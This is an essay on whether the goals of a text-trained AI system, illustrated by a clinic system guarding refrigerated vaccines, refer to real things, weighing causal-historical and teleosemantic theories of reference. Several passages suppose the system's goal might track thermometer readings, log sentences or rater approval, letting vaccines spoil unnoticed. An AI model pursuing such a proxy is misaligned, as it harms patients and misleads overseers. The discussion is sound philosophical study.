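# What the goals of a text-trained AI system are about: causal-historical and teleosemantic accounts

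## What it means for a goal to be about something

An AI system that has learned only from text can have, or seem to have, goals that concern physical things. Suppose a clinic puts such a system in charge of its cold storage, and researchers who examine the system report that it has the goal "keep the vaccines in the clinic's refrigerator cold". The system has never seen or touched a vaccine vial, and it has received only strings of characters, both in training and at the clinic. What makes its goal about the vials in the refrigerator, if it is about them? Philosophers have two well-developed theories of how words and thoughts come to be about things, the causal-historical theory and teleosemantics. Since about 2021, several philosophers have applied one or the other to language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Most of that work concerns words and beliefs. The question is more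 practical for goals, because what a goal is about determines what counts as achieving it.

The goal could be about something other than the vials. The refrigerator's thermometer sends its readings to the system as text, so the goal could be about the readings. It could also be about the sentence "the vaccines are at 5 °C" appearing in the daily log, or about the approval of the people who rated the system's answers during training. Or the state that the researchers found could be about nothing, and "keep the vaccines cold" could be only their convenient label for it. While the refrigerator and the thermometer both work, nobody at the clinic would notice any difference between these possibilities. If the thermometer sticks at 5 °C and the refrigerator then fails, the system still achieves its goal if that goal is about the readings, but not if it is about the vials.

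### What a report of a goal amounts to

People often speak loosely of goals. They say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm, which predicts what the thermostat does without implying that anything inside it stands for the room. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting an internal state as a goal if the model settles on it before acting, can carry it out by different means in different surroundings, and sustains it while acting.

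Their test used Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model, and prompts that each listed several small programming jobs. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another, whose combined output encodes the next job. When they fed that output into a separate run of the model and asked what operation was under way, the model produced an English description, such as "I'm checking if a word is a palindrome". Descriptions taken three tokens (short pieces of text) before the code for the job began matched what the model went on to write in at least 90% of cases. When they transplanted the same output into a half-written program in another programming language, the model began the same job there about 87% of the time.

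That is good evidence of a state that guides action, but it leaves open what the state is about. The English description is more text from the same model, so any doubt about whether the model's words refer to things in the world applies to the description too. Palindromes are also an easy case because a palindrome, unlike a vial, is a string of characters, which is what the model receives.

Goals are sometimes easier to find in one system than in another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* discusses language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and keep their goals as ordinary sentences in a readable store. One could open the clinic system's store and read "keep the vaccines cold", but something would still have to connect that sentence to the vials.

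### Content, reference and satisfaction

The content of a word or inner state is what it is about, or what it represents as being so. Reference is the narrower relation between a word or inner state and the particular thing or kind it picks out. "Vaccine" refers to a kind of medicine, and "the clinic's refrigerator" refers to one appliance. In the example, the system acquired the word "vaccine" in training, but it can identify the clinic only from the manager's message.

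A belief is a descriptive state, which is correct or incorrect depending on how things are. If the system represents the refrigerator as being at 5 °C when it is at 11 °C, the representation is incorrect and the system ought to revise it. Goals and desires are directive states, which are fulfilled or unfulfilled depending on what comes about. When the refrigerator is at 11 °C, the goal of keeping it cold is unfulfilled rather than incorrect, and the remedy is to cool the refrigerator. Philosophers call the state of affairs that would fulfil a goal its satisfaction condition. If "vaccines" in the system's goal refers to vaccines, the satisfaction condition involves the temperature of some vials. If the word refers to nothing, no change inside the refrigerator could fulfil the goal.

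Marks can also have meaning merely because somebody reads meaning into them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam in which ants happen to trace the English sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved the result. The ants have said nothing, although a passerby could read their trail as a sentence. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) calls aboutness that outsiders attribute to a system "derived intentionality", where "intentionality" is the philosopher's word for being about something and has no special link to intending. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use the contrasting term "intrinsic meaning"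 for meaning that does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a system's intrinsic meaning may depend on facts outside the system. Luke's message, for example, owes its meaning partly to events long before he read the name "Peano". But intrinsic meaning cannot depend on a reader's interpretation. They also explain why language models pose a problem that photocopiers do not. A photocopied letter means what its author meant, but a language model mostly produces sentences that no person has written, so a reader cannot trace them to an author. Appealing to a reader's interpretation is especially inadequate for goals. The clinic's system acts through the night, when nobody is reading its log, and a goal that existed only in the manager's interpretation would not explain what the system does then.

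### How a language model is trained

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they cut a large body of human writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses these vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. Gradient descent then slightly changes each of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. If the text reads "store the vaccine in the refrigerator", the adjustment makes "refrigerator" a little more probable after the first five words. Over many such adjustments, words that appear in similar contexts come to have similar vectors, so "fridge" ends up close to "refrigerator" even though nobody ever shows the model a refrigerator.

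A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, which may or may not amount to answering a question. Feedback training makes it more useful. People score the model's outputs, or a second model that imitates people's preferences does, or an automatic check does, such as running a piece of code to see whether it works. Training then adjusts the weights further to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Heylighen (2026) explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that feedback alone would not be enough, because teaching a model language and general knowledge that way would take far too many judgements. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the clinic's system keeps what it picks up from a day's messages as text in its input.

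The leading models of 2026 take in images as well as text and use tools, including search, code and other software. Some developers also train models on camera images together with a robot's movements. The text-only case is still worth studying because, without sight or touch, whatever connects the goal to the vials must come through language or training. Adding a camera would not by itself establish what the goal is about. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model with image input may represent only patterns among pixels unless it has the right history of learning.

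### The sceptical argument

It is natural to think at first that a text-trained system could not have a goal about vaccines at all. The argument has the following steps.

1. The system has had contact with text and never with vaccines.
2. A word or inner state can refer to a thing only if the system that uses it has had contact with the thing. So nothing in the system refers to vaccines.
3. A goal about vaccines has to include something that refers to vaccines. So the system has no such goal.
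4. The AI goals that people fear are goals about the physical world. So there is less to fear from a text-trained system than people suppose.

Two thought experiments have done most to make the demand for contact persuasive. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning that was not merely "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) traces this question back to Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who handles Chinese symbols by rule alone. Harnad compared the computer to a learner with no language who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up is defined only by more strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which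 Harnad co-wrote, treats this as an infinite regress. Definitions can teach the learner new words once the learner knows what enough of the defining words mean, and that first knowledge almost certainly comes from the ability to pick out things with the senses and the body.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in one speaker's place. They argue that a question about how to build a coconut catapult would expose the octopus, because it has never encountered a coconut. They conclude that a system trained only on form (the shapes and arrangement of words) has no way to learn meaning.

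Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models now give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their retelling, the speakers may never notice the octopus. That version predicts no testable failure and rests on the reader's judgement that the octopus's messages mean nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen also point out that Bender and Koller ask whether a system could learn the link between a word and a thing, which is a different question from whether its words have that link. Luke could not tell Peano from Gödel, but he still said something about Peano. The sceptical argument depends on the claim that the system's words lack the link, so the octopus example supports it less directly than it seems to.

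The software architect Brendan Dixon comes close to making the whole argument in Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator* (2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book that year predicted that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Dixon reasons that models train on tokens, that tokens such as "thera" and "pist" mean nothing, that training can therefore gather only correlations, and that without meaning there is no mind. Dixon expects people who see this to worry less. The appeal to tokens is weaker than an appeal to the system's lack of contact with the world, because letters mean nothing either, yet people read meaningful words made of them. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) is a better source for the move from reference to goals. It holds that a system that only manipulates symbols cannot assign value to one state of the world over another, because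 value has to come from a connection to things in the system's environment, though this connection does not require a body.

The last step is doubtful even if the others hold. A system whose goal concerned only thermometer readings would still control the refrigerator, and might let the vaccines spoil. A system that cannot have goals about vaccines or patients also cannot have the goal of keeping either safe. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) makes a similar point about an AI whose inner states have contents unlike any human concept. Its designers could not give it the rule that no AI may injure a human being, because that rule uses human concepts of injury and risk.

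Other writers reach the reassuring conclusion without relying on a theory of reference. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, wrote that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" because they are not conscious. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. According to the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), the philosopher Anthony Chemero holds that language models care about nothing because they have no bodies and no survival to care about. Heylighen and Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, both argue that natural selection gave living things drives to preserve themselves, and that nothing comparable has shaped language models. A theory of reference would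 not refute any of these arguments, since the clinic's system could have a goal that is about the vials and still have no wish to survive.

Some also object that a program which only writes text cannot affect the physical world. Olle Häggström, in slides for an Informatics Europe webinar, answers that such a program can get people to act for it. But something can affect a thing without having a goal about it, as when a power cut warms refrigerated vaccines.

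### Two proposed answers

According to the causal-historical theory, which Saul Kripke and Putnam made prominent in the 1970s, a name refers to whatever stands at the start of the chain of uses that led to the present use, so a speaker does not need contact with what a word refers to. On this view, the texts in a model's training data are more than shapes, because the word "vaccine" already referred to vaccines when people wrote them. Mandelkern and Linzen think this history may be enough for the model's word to refer to vaccines too, though they do not claim to have settled the question.

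According to teleosemantics, what a state is about depends on what it, or the system that uses it, was selected to do. An inner state of a model would be about the temperature of vaccines if it carried information about that temperature and training had kept it for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a view of this kind and find the clearest cases in feedback training that rewards factual accuracy, since whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. Another proposal bases reference on a similarity of structure between a model's vectors and what they represent. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, lists this as one of five positions in the literature and favours combining it with chains of communication.

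An account of content need not settle whether a model is conscious or understands anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that theirs does not, since a system could have states with content and lack a mind. The philosopher Grindrod uses Ruth Millikan's theory of linguistic functions to argue that the words a model produces are about things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if Grindrod is right, it does not follow that the model has any mental properties. Readers who reserve the word "goal" for conscious agents can use "directive state" instead, but they will still have to ask whether the state in the clinic's system is about vials, readings or ratings.

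## Whether a name's reference passes through training text to a model

The sceptical argument assumes that a system's words can refer only to things the system has had contact with. Kripke and Putnam rejected that assumption for people decades before the debate about language models.

Earlier philosophers, including Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, held that a name refers to its bearer through a description. On their view, "Einstein" refers to Einstein because speakers associate the name with a description true only of him. Kripke replied that many speakers have no such description and that some have a wrong one. One person may know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which is true of many other people. Another may have heard only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, which he did not. The first person still refers to Cicero and the second to Einstein, so the second says something false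 about Einstein when repeating the claim.

According to *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch, 2025), Kripke's alternative has two parts. Someone first fixes a name's reference by pointing to the bearer or describing it, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. In Kripke's example, parents name their baby Richard Feynman and talk about him to friends, and the name spreads until a stranger hears it in a marketplace. The stranger can now refer to Feynman without knowing any of his physics or remembering who mentioned him. Kripke also required the learner to intend to keep the name's existing reference, because someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. This requirement raises a separate problem for models.

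Words for kinds of stuff work in much the same way. Michael Devitt describes in *Reference* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) how people apply a word such as "gold" to some samples, after which it refers to everything with the same internal structure. For gold, that structure is the atomic number 79, so people could refer to gold long before they knew anything about atoms. Putnam added that speakers rely on one another's knowledge, a reliance philosophers call deference. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and says "that's a beech" is still mistaken, because their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

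### Twin Earth and Madagascar

Putnam used a thought experiment to argue that two speakers can have the same beliefs and still refer to different things with the same word. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Before the discovery of chemistry, a speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth believe the same things about what they call "water" and use the word on the same occasions. But the speaker on Earth refers to H2O, and the counterpart refers to XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people on Earth could truly say "There is no water on Twin Earth". They add that the chemists who later identified H2O made a discovery about water and did not change the meaning of the word. The two speakers differ only in which liquid people were dealing with when the word came into use.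 If models' words refer at all, two identical models trained on the two planets' texts would differ in the same way.

The philosopher Gareth Evans described a real case that counts against the simplest version of Kripke's picture. "Madagascar" began, in a slightly different form, as a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island, and others followed him. He meant to use the word as his informants did, so an unbroken chain leads from today's speakers back to the mainland, but "Madagascar" now refers to the island.

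Evans concluded that a name refers to the main source of the information its users associate with it. Almost everything people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island. Devitt's remedy is to count more than one naming. People kept visiting the island and calling it "Madagascar", and each encounter tied the name to the island again.

Both remedies can be adapted to a model, though Evans's takes some work. Evans had people's beliefs in mind, and Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have none. Koch replaces beliefs with the statistics that a model stores about the words surrounding a name. Those statistics come from human texts, so the name in the model's output refers to whatever was the main source of the writers' information. Koch admits that this is only a sketch. Even so, Madagascar poses no special difficulty for models, because the name had changed its bearer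 centuries before most of their training text existed. A model would miss only a change made after its training.

### Mandelkern and Linzen's argument

Mandelkern and Linzen apply the theory to language models. Their argument comes down to four steps.

1. What a word refers to depends on the history that connects its use to a thing. The user need not have met the thing, be able to recognise it or have true beliefs about it.
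2. The words in a model's training texts have such histories, because people wrote them to talk about things.
3. A model's use of a word continues that history in the right way.
4. So the model's word refers to the same thing.

The case of Luke, the logic student, supports the first step. Suppose all he has ever read about Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His only substantial description of Peano fits Gödel, but his text message is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen adapt a reply of Kripke's to argue that Luke's reference doesn't depend on a fallback description either, such as "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano". If both mathematicians had gone by the name Georg Kreisel while they lived, and people had given them their present names only later, that description would be false of Peano, but Luke would still be referring to him.

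They leave the third step open. In its favour, they observe that current models use language much as people do, which makes the models more like Luke than like the ants. Models also draw the expected inferences, for instance that an elm is a tree, and Putnam thought that using a word to refer might require some grasp of this kind. This support is rather thin, because the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth also behave alike and draw the same inferences, yet their words refer to different liquids. If history matters and behaviour does not settle what a word refers to, one has to look at what happens to a name as it passes from training text to a model.

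### From Peano to a model's output

Peano's parents named him in 1858. People who knew him passed the name on in conversation, letters and mathematical papers, and historians and encyclopedia writers learned it from them. Kripke's theory covers these steps as it stands. The resulting texts contain mistakes, such as the sentence Luke read, but a false sentence about Peano passes on his name as well as a true one does.

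Developers then cut the texts into tokens. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, argue that this step breaks the chain of reference, because tokens often fail to match words or the meaningful parts of words. The tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and no community has a history of using "lessness". "Peano" might become "Pe" and "ano". But a tokeniser can rejoin the pieces without loss. Telegraph clerks similarly turned dots and dashes back into letters, and the names in telegrams still referred. The history belongs to the whole word, which the sequence of tokens preserves.

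A more serious problem is that training adjusts weights that are also used for every other word, rather than storing sentences about Peano, and the trained model can run without the texts. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that the causal chain ends at training, because training uses people's sentences only as data about which words tend to follow which. Wheeler compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. Kant and A. J. Ayer wrote those books to express thoughts, but their purpose is irrelevant to the count.

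The comparison with counting "and"s understates how much training keeps. Shuffling all the words in the books would leave that count unchanged, but a model trained on the shuffled books would make quite different predictions. To predict the words around "Peano", a model's predictions have to reflect the fact that the name occurs near "axioms", "arithmetic" and "Turin". It occurs near them because people were writing about a man who taught in Turin and worked on the axioms of arithmetic. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes the general process, in which people's practice of referring to things leaves traces in the relations among words, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

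So a causal path runs from Peano to the weights, but it may not be the right kind for reference. Tree rings also depend causally on past summers and do not refer to them. Wheeler agrees that the human origin of the texts matters, and holds that a duplicate of a language model that arose by accident would not state truths. But Wheeler thinks the connection depends on what the designers meant the system to do, and that a model takes no part in a chain of communication.

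In Koch's version of the argument, what matters is that a name's reference stays steady. People who learn a name keep its reference steady by intending to use it as others do. Training keeps it steady in a model, because developers build models to go on using words as the training texts use them. Unlike tree rings, which only record past summers, a model continues a practice, since it produces new sentences that use "Peano" much as the old ones did. Koch accepts that developers could train a system to depart from human usage, but they currently don't, so the name doesn't acquire a new referent, as "Napoleon" does when someone gives that name to an aardvark.

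In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green (2025) objects to Koch's statement that models apply words in "just the same way" as the texts do. Green notes that people do not appear to learn words by building vectors out of statistics, and that a text may record somebody looking at a beach ball and calling it red, which a system without sight cannot do. In a reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch explains that the statement was about what developers build models to do with words, whatever the mechanism. As for the beach ball, the causal theory never required speakers to be able to recognise what they name. Koch's argument is the stronger one here. It is weaker for feedback training, which Koch treats as further practice in imitating people. Feedback training rewards high scores, and a model might sometimes score better by using a word in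 a way no human writer has.

Many of the names a model produces have more than one bearer. Green's example is "Aristotle", which in training text sometimes refers to the philosopher and sometimes to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. A mention of the four causes points to the philosopher, and a mention of Jackie Onassis to the magnate, but Green allows that in some sentences nothing settles which man is meant. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss "kiwi", which can mean a fruit or a bird, and cite research on BERT, an early language model. BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word form a separate cluster for each sense, which suggests that training can keep the histories of two senses apart even when they share a spelling. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that a model trained on such varied text may belong to many speech communities at once. Its words may then often be indeterminate,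 meaning that several referents fit the facts equally well. Mandelkern and Linzen think the same is true of people to a smaller degree.

### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, doubts that a chain of this kind would be enough even if it reached the model intact. Ostertag's target is the idea that a word's natural history is what grounds its reference, which Ostertag calls naive externalism. (Externalism is the view that facts outside a speaker's mind help to fix what the speaker's words refer to.)

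The objection relies on the view that explaining why something is so means explaining why it is so rather than something else, which requires a difference between the two. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that only untreated syphilis can lead to, but José and Maryan do not. If José and Maryan never had syphilis, John's untreated syphilis explains the contrast. It would not explain why John developed paresis when another person with untreated syphilis did not.

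Natural history passes this test when the contrast is with Twin Earth. People on Earth have always dealt with H2O and never with XYZ, which explains why their word "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ. But this history can't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Every drop that anyone has ever called "water" contained oxygen, so a chain that leads back to H2O also leads back to oxygen.

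Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could settle what "water" refers to. But whenever chemists are in the presence of water, they are also in the presence of oxygen. One could count only what they say about pure samples, but chemists also ask for a glass of ordinary drinking water. Even in the laboratory, what counts as water varies, because an isotope-sensitive study needs a stricter standard than a warm bath for a reaction. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to exactly the right uses, and a naive externalist cannot explain how they do this without appealing to their beliefs or their abilities to recognize things, which the naive externalist has given up.

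This objection works against the bare claim that history fixes reference. But it applies to people as much as to models, and people's word "water" does refer to water. Something besides the causal chain must therefore rule out oxygen, probably something in the original naming. Koch, following the philosopher Christian Nimtz, takes "water" to apply to whatever is the same liquid as that in certain samples. The samples contain oxygen, but oxygen is not the liquid in them. The people who introduced the word, and those who kept applying it to fresh samples, were interested in the liquid. Later speakers do not have to single it out again, because they borrow a word that others have already attached to it.

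A model could do the same if it can borrow a word's reference at all. Ostertag sees no barrier in principle if models can intend to refer as others do, or if reference does not require deference, but doubts that either condition holds. The objection therefore counts only against the view that a word's history is enough for a model to refer with it. Whether a model can refer then depends on what it takes to pass a name on. Koch's proposal about training is an answer to that question, and the argument about oxygen does not count against it.

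### Which words have a chain to pass on

Baggio and Murphy grant Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for proper names and for natural-kind words such as "water". They object that all the examples are of these two kinds, which tempts readers to extend the result to every word. Nobody could have pointed to democracy and named it, and Baggio and Murphy think that words such as "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" trace back to concepts, which people form from what they feel, know and do. Words such as "here", "now" and "us" raise a different problem, because what they refer to depends on who is speaking and where. It is hard to say what place a language model's "here" would refer to.

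Koch sets a wider boundary. Drawing on Nimtz and the philosopher Sally Haslanger, Koch argues that people can introduce a word through examples if the examples belong to a reasonably objective type, and that such types exist in society as well as in nature. Words of this kind include "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball. Green replies that this still leaves out much of the language, including "if", "every" and "might", which affect whether sentences are true but don't stand for anything.

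Baggio and Murphy also disagree with the theory on a more basic point. They hold that it is people who refer, using words, grammar and a mental model of the world, and not words on their own. In one of their examples, John and James chase each other, John athletically but not skilfully, and James skilfully but not athletically. If both descriptions referred to one event in the world, that event would have to be both skilful and unskilful. They conclude that such sentences reflect how human minds divide up what happens. If they are right, the causal-historical theory fails for people too, and the sceptic about models needs another explanation of how people use words to refer to things in the world.

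Another of their examples supports their argument less than they suppose. They ask whether a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would have any philosophical importance, even if it became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, and they consider the answer obvious. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because on their view the model would lack a history of use, and ant trails have none for it to inherit.

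Baggio and Murphy still want to call a model's statements true or false. If a system summarises research on electrons, readers need to check the summary against the facts about electrons. Baggio and Murphy suggest that the system's text is about electrons because it has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it, although the system itself cannot refer to electrons. That may be enough for checking summaries, but it is too imprecise for goals, since a sentence can have vaccines as its subject matter without specifying which vials would have to be cold to fulfil it.

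### Borrowed contact

Harnad objects that indirect grounding depends on some words being grounded directly. In a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad responds to an anonymous correspondent who had suggested that models are grounded indirectly through other people's experience, just as blind people learn about colours from people who can see. The response extends the dictionary argument. About 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest, but the user has to be able to recognise the things those 1,000 words stand for and do something with them, which Harnad calls direct grounding. Blind people can do this with a great many things, which lets them understand what others tell them about colour. In Harnad's view, a system that has only text cannot do this with anything, so its words have meaning only for its readers.

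The post also criticises Coelho Mollo and Millière, who argue that a system with no body and no input besides text can refer to things if it stands in the right causal-historical relations to the world. Ordinary testimony, the knowledge that people get from what others say and write, suggests that such relations can run through other people. For example, most people who talk about enriched uranium have never encountered any, but their word "uranium" still refers to uranium. Koch notes that on Evans's and Devitt's theories, a name's reference can pass along a chain of testimony that ends in somebody's first-hand experience.

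The example refutes the view that speakers must have met each thing they name, but Harnad does not hold that view. The newspaper reader has handled metals and felt heat, and so has directly grounded words through which "uranium" can be grounded indirectly. Luke has such words too. Since no ordinary person learns everything by testimony, Mandelkern and Linzen invent somebody who does. Izzy has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and lets him answer with his brainwaves. In time he becomes a competent correspondent, who can write "Get me out of here!" or repeat Luke's mistake about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to judge that Izzy refers to Peano, even though, on Harnad's test, he has no grounded words to start from.

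Judgements about Izzy are unlikely to change anyone's mind, but the case isolates the disagreement. Harnad's comparison with a dictionary does not fit Kripke's chain, which leads back to people who had direct contact with the thing. Harnad has to insist that the system using the word have that contact itself. This is reasonable if the question is whether the words mean anything to the system, which is how Harnad often puts it. As a condition on what the words refer to, it needs a further argument, which the post does not offer beyond defining grounding as the ability to recognise and handle things. A system might therefore have a goal whose words refer to vaccines without understanding any of those words in Harnad's sense.

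### "Refrigerator" and "vaccine"

Of the words in the clinic system's goal, "vaccine" fits the theory best, although its reference has changed. The word comes from the Latin for "of cows" and goes back to Edward Jenner's inoculations with cowpox in the 1790s. In 1881 Louis Pasteur deliberately extended it to inoculations against other diseases. If only the first naming counted, the system's goal would be about cowpox. If later namings also count, as Devitt proposes, "vaccine" in the system's output refers to what we now call vaccines, because nearly all the texts it trained on use the word that way.

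"Refrigerator" falls outside the narrow class that Baggio and Murphy allow, because refrigerators share a purpose rather than an atomic structure like that shared by samples of gold. Koch's wider class can include it, and Putnam thought that words for manufactured things, such as "pencil", work much like "water". The boundary of the kind is less sharp, and usage may not settle whether a walk-in cold room counts, but an ordinary clinic refrigerator clearly does.

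The manager's message, not the training text, specifies which refrigerator the system is to look after. Koch notes that a model can pick up a name from a user's message, with a reference that lasts only as long as the conversation. In a similar case described by Wheeler, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel". The name refers to whichever of them gave it to the bank, even though nobody at the bank is thinking of either man. In the same way, "the refrigerator" in the system's log can refer to the appliance the manager was writing about.

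"Cold" is a harder case. Green says that "The metal is not warm enough" has no definite content until we know whether the speaker is keeping a plate of food warm or working iron. For most vaccines, "cold" means between 2 and 8 °C, and freezing ruins some of them. Those limits come from what the clinic wants the vaccines for, not from an original naming of coldness, and Green expects people, not the model, to fill in this kind of content.

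On the causal-historical theory, the sentence "keep the vaccines in the clinic's refrigerator cold" is about vials and an appliance, not thermometer readings or ratings, since people have not used "vaccine" for either. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, make their case for words and leave open whether a model itself refers to anything. Their arguments apply directly to a goal that the system keeps as a sentence in a readable store. But if the goal is a pattern of activity inside the model, such as the one Sen Sharma and colleagues found, someone still has to show that the pattern inherits its content from the word.

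## Whether a model's words can refer without intentions of its own

In Kripke's chain, each new speaker must intend to use a name as earlier speakers did. Koch thinks that the way developers build a language model takes the place of this intention, but other philosophers doubt that anything could replace it. If they are right, the chain that starts with vaccines reaches the training texts of the clinic's system but not the sentences the system writes.

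### The argument that words need intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the fullest case that a word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its user has certain intentions. They argue that models lack these intentions, so what models write is strictly meaningless.

In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners naturally take her to mean the equipment, and on that reading her sentence is true. Yet most people, they expect, would judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Words with only one dictionary sense raise the same problem. "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is true if the speaker is comparing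 him with other boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even plain words depend on a speaker's intentions, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages and the speaker has to pick one set of conventions. "Boot" means footwear in Canada and can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain. But intention alone does not settle which conventions apply. Sita cannot use "boot" for the luggage space among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

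The intentions need not be conscious, and a speaker may be unable to articulate them. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the sports equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept causes her to say "bat", Hattiangadi and Schoubye count that causal link as her implicit intention. This is a modest requirement, so their argument depends heavily on their reasons for thinking that models fail to meet it.

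### Whether models lack them

They give several reasons. Like Baggio and Murphy, they object that tokenisers cut up text without regard to units of meaning. The network works on numbers that could just as well encode amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, so it cannot tell that it is dealing with language. The word "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. At every stage, the model is trained to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. When Sita explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on beliefs about the subway, whereas a model computes which tokens are likely to follow the question and picks among them partly at random.

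The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, repeatedly recomputes each word's vector from the words around it, so "bat" near "cave" ends up with a different vector from "bat" near "wicket". This is consistent with research on BERT, which found that the vectors for ambiguous words form separate clusters for their different senses. These vectors also affect what the model writes next.

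In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea raises a more general difficulty with arguing from the mechanism, which is that a description of neurons firing includes no intentions either, yet people have them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves define an implicit intention as a connection from an inner representation to behaviour. The state that Sen Sharma and colleagues found in a coding model roughly fits this definition, since it encodes the next job and brings about the code for it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably answer that such a state represents nothing beyond text. But to say that, they must already know that nothing in a model is about the world, so their argument adds less to the original sceptical argument than it first seems to.

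### Deference and photocopies

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the claim that referring requires an intention. They thought the intention could only be a slight one, a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they saw no clear reason why a model could not have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention might settle whether someone is speaking Canadian or British English, but it cannot settle which sense of "bat" someone means. They add that deference also requires a mind. Someone who learns the name "Peano" from a webpage acquires a concept there, and she defers to the page's author because that concept leads her to use the name. If she later called her aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept. In their view, models acquire neither concept.

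One of their cases supports the other side. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and reports this without knowing which kind of bat it is. Her word means whatever the first speaker meant. They think people rarely use words this way, but a model that takes over a word from its instructions does so constantly. They allow in passing that "tall" in a model's output might get its meaning from the user's prompt. If the clinic's manager writes "check the seal", meaning the rubber strip around the refrigerator door, and the system logs "seal checked", the manager's intention can determine what "seal" means in both places. It is therefore easier to explain what a goal refers to when a person has stated it than when the system arrives at it unprompted.

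Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that even new sentences can inherit their meaning, much as a photocopied letter does. They imagine a simple program that swaps the names in a sentence for other names from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program took the name and the rest of the sentence from meaningful text and kept the grammar intact. They argue that a language model does something similar on a larger scale. It writes intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, and it would write gibberish if developers trained it on that instead.

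In reply, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the meanings make no difference to the model. This is true, but a photocopier would also print the same marks from a book in either language, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. Their argument is stronger when they say that a copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* owes its meaning to what Carson intended. A model's new sentence has no author whose intentions could settle whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment.

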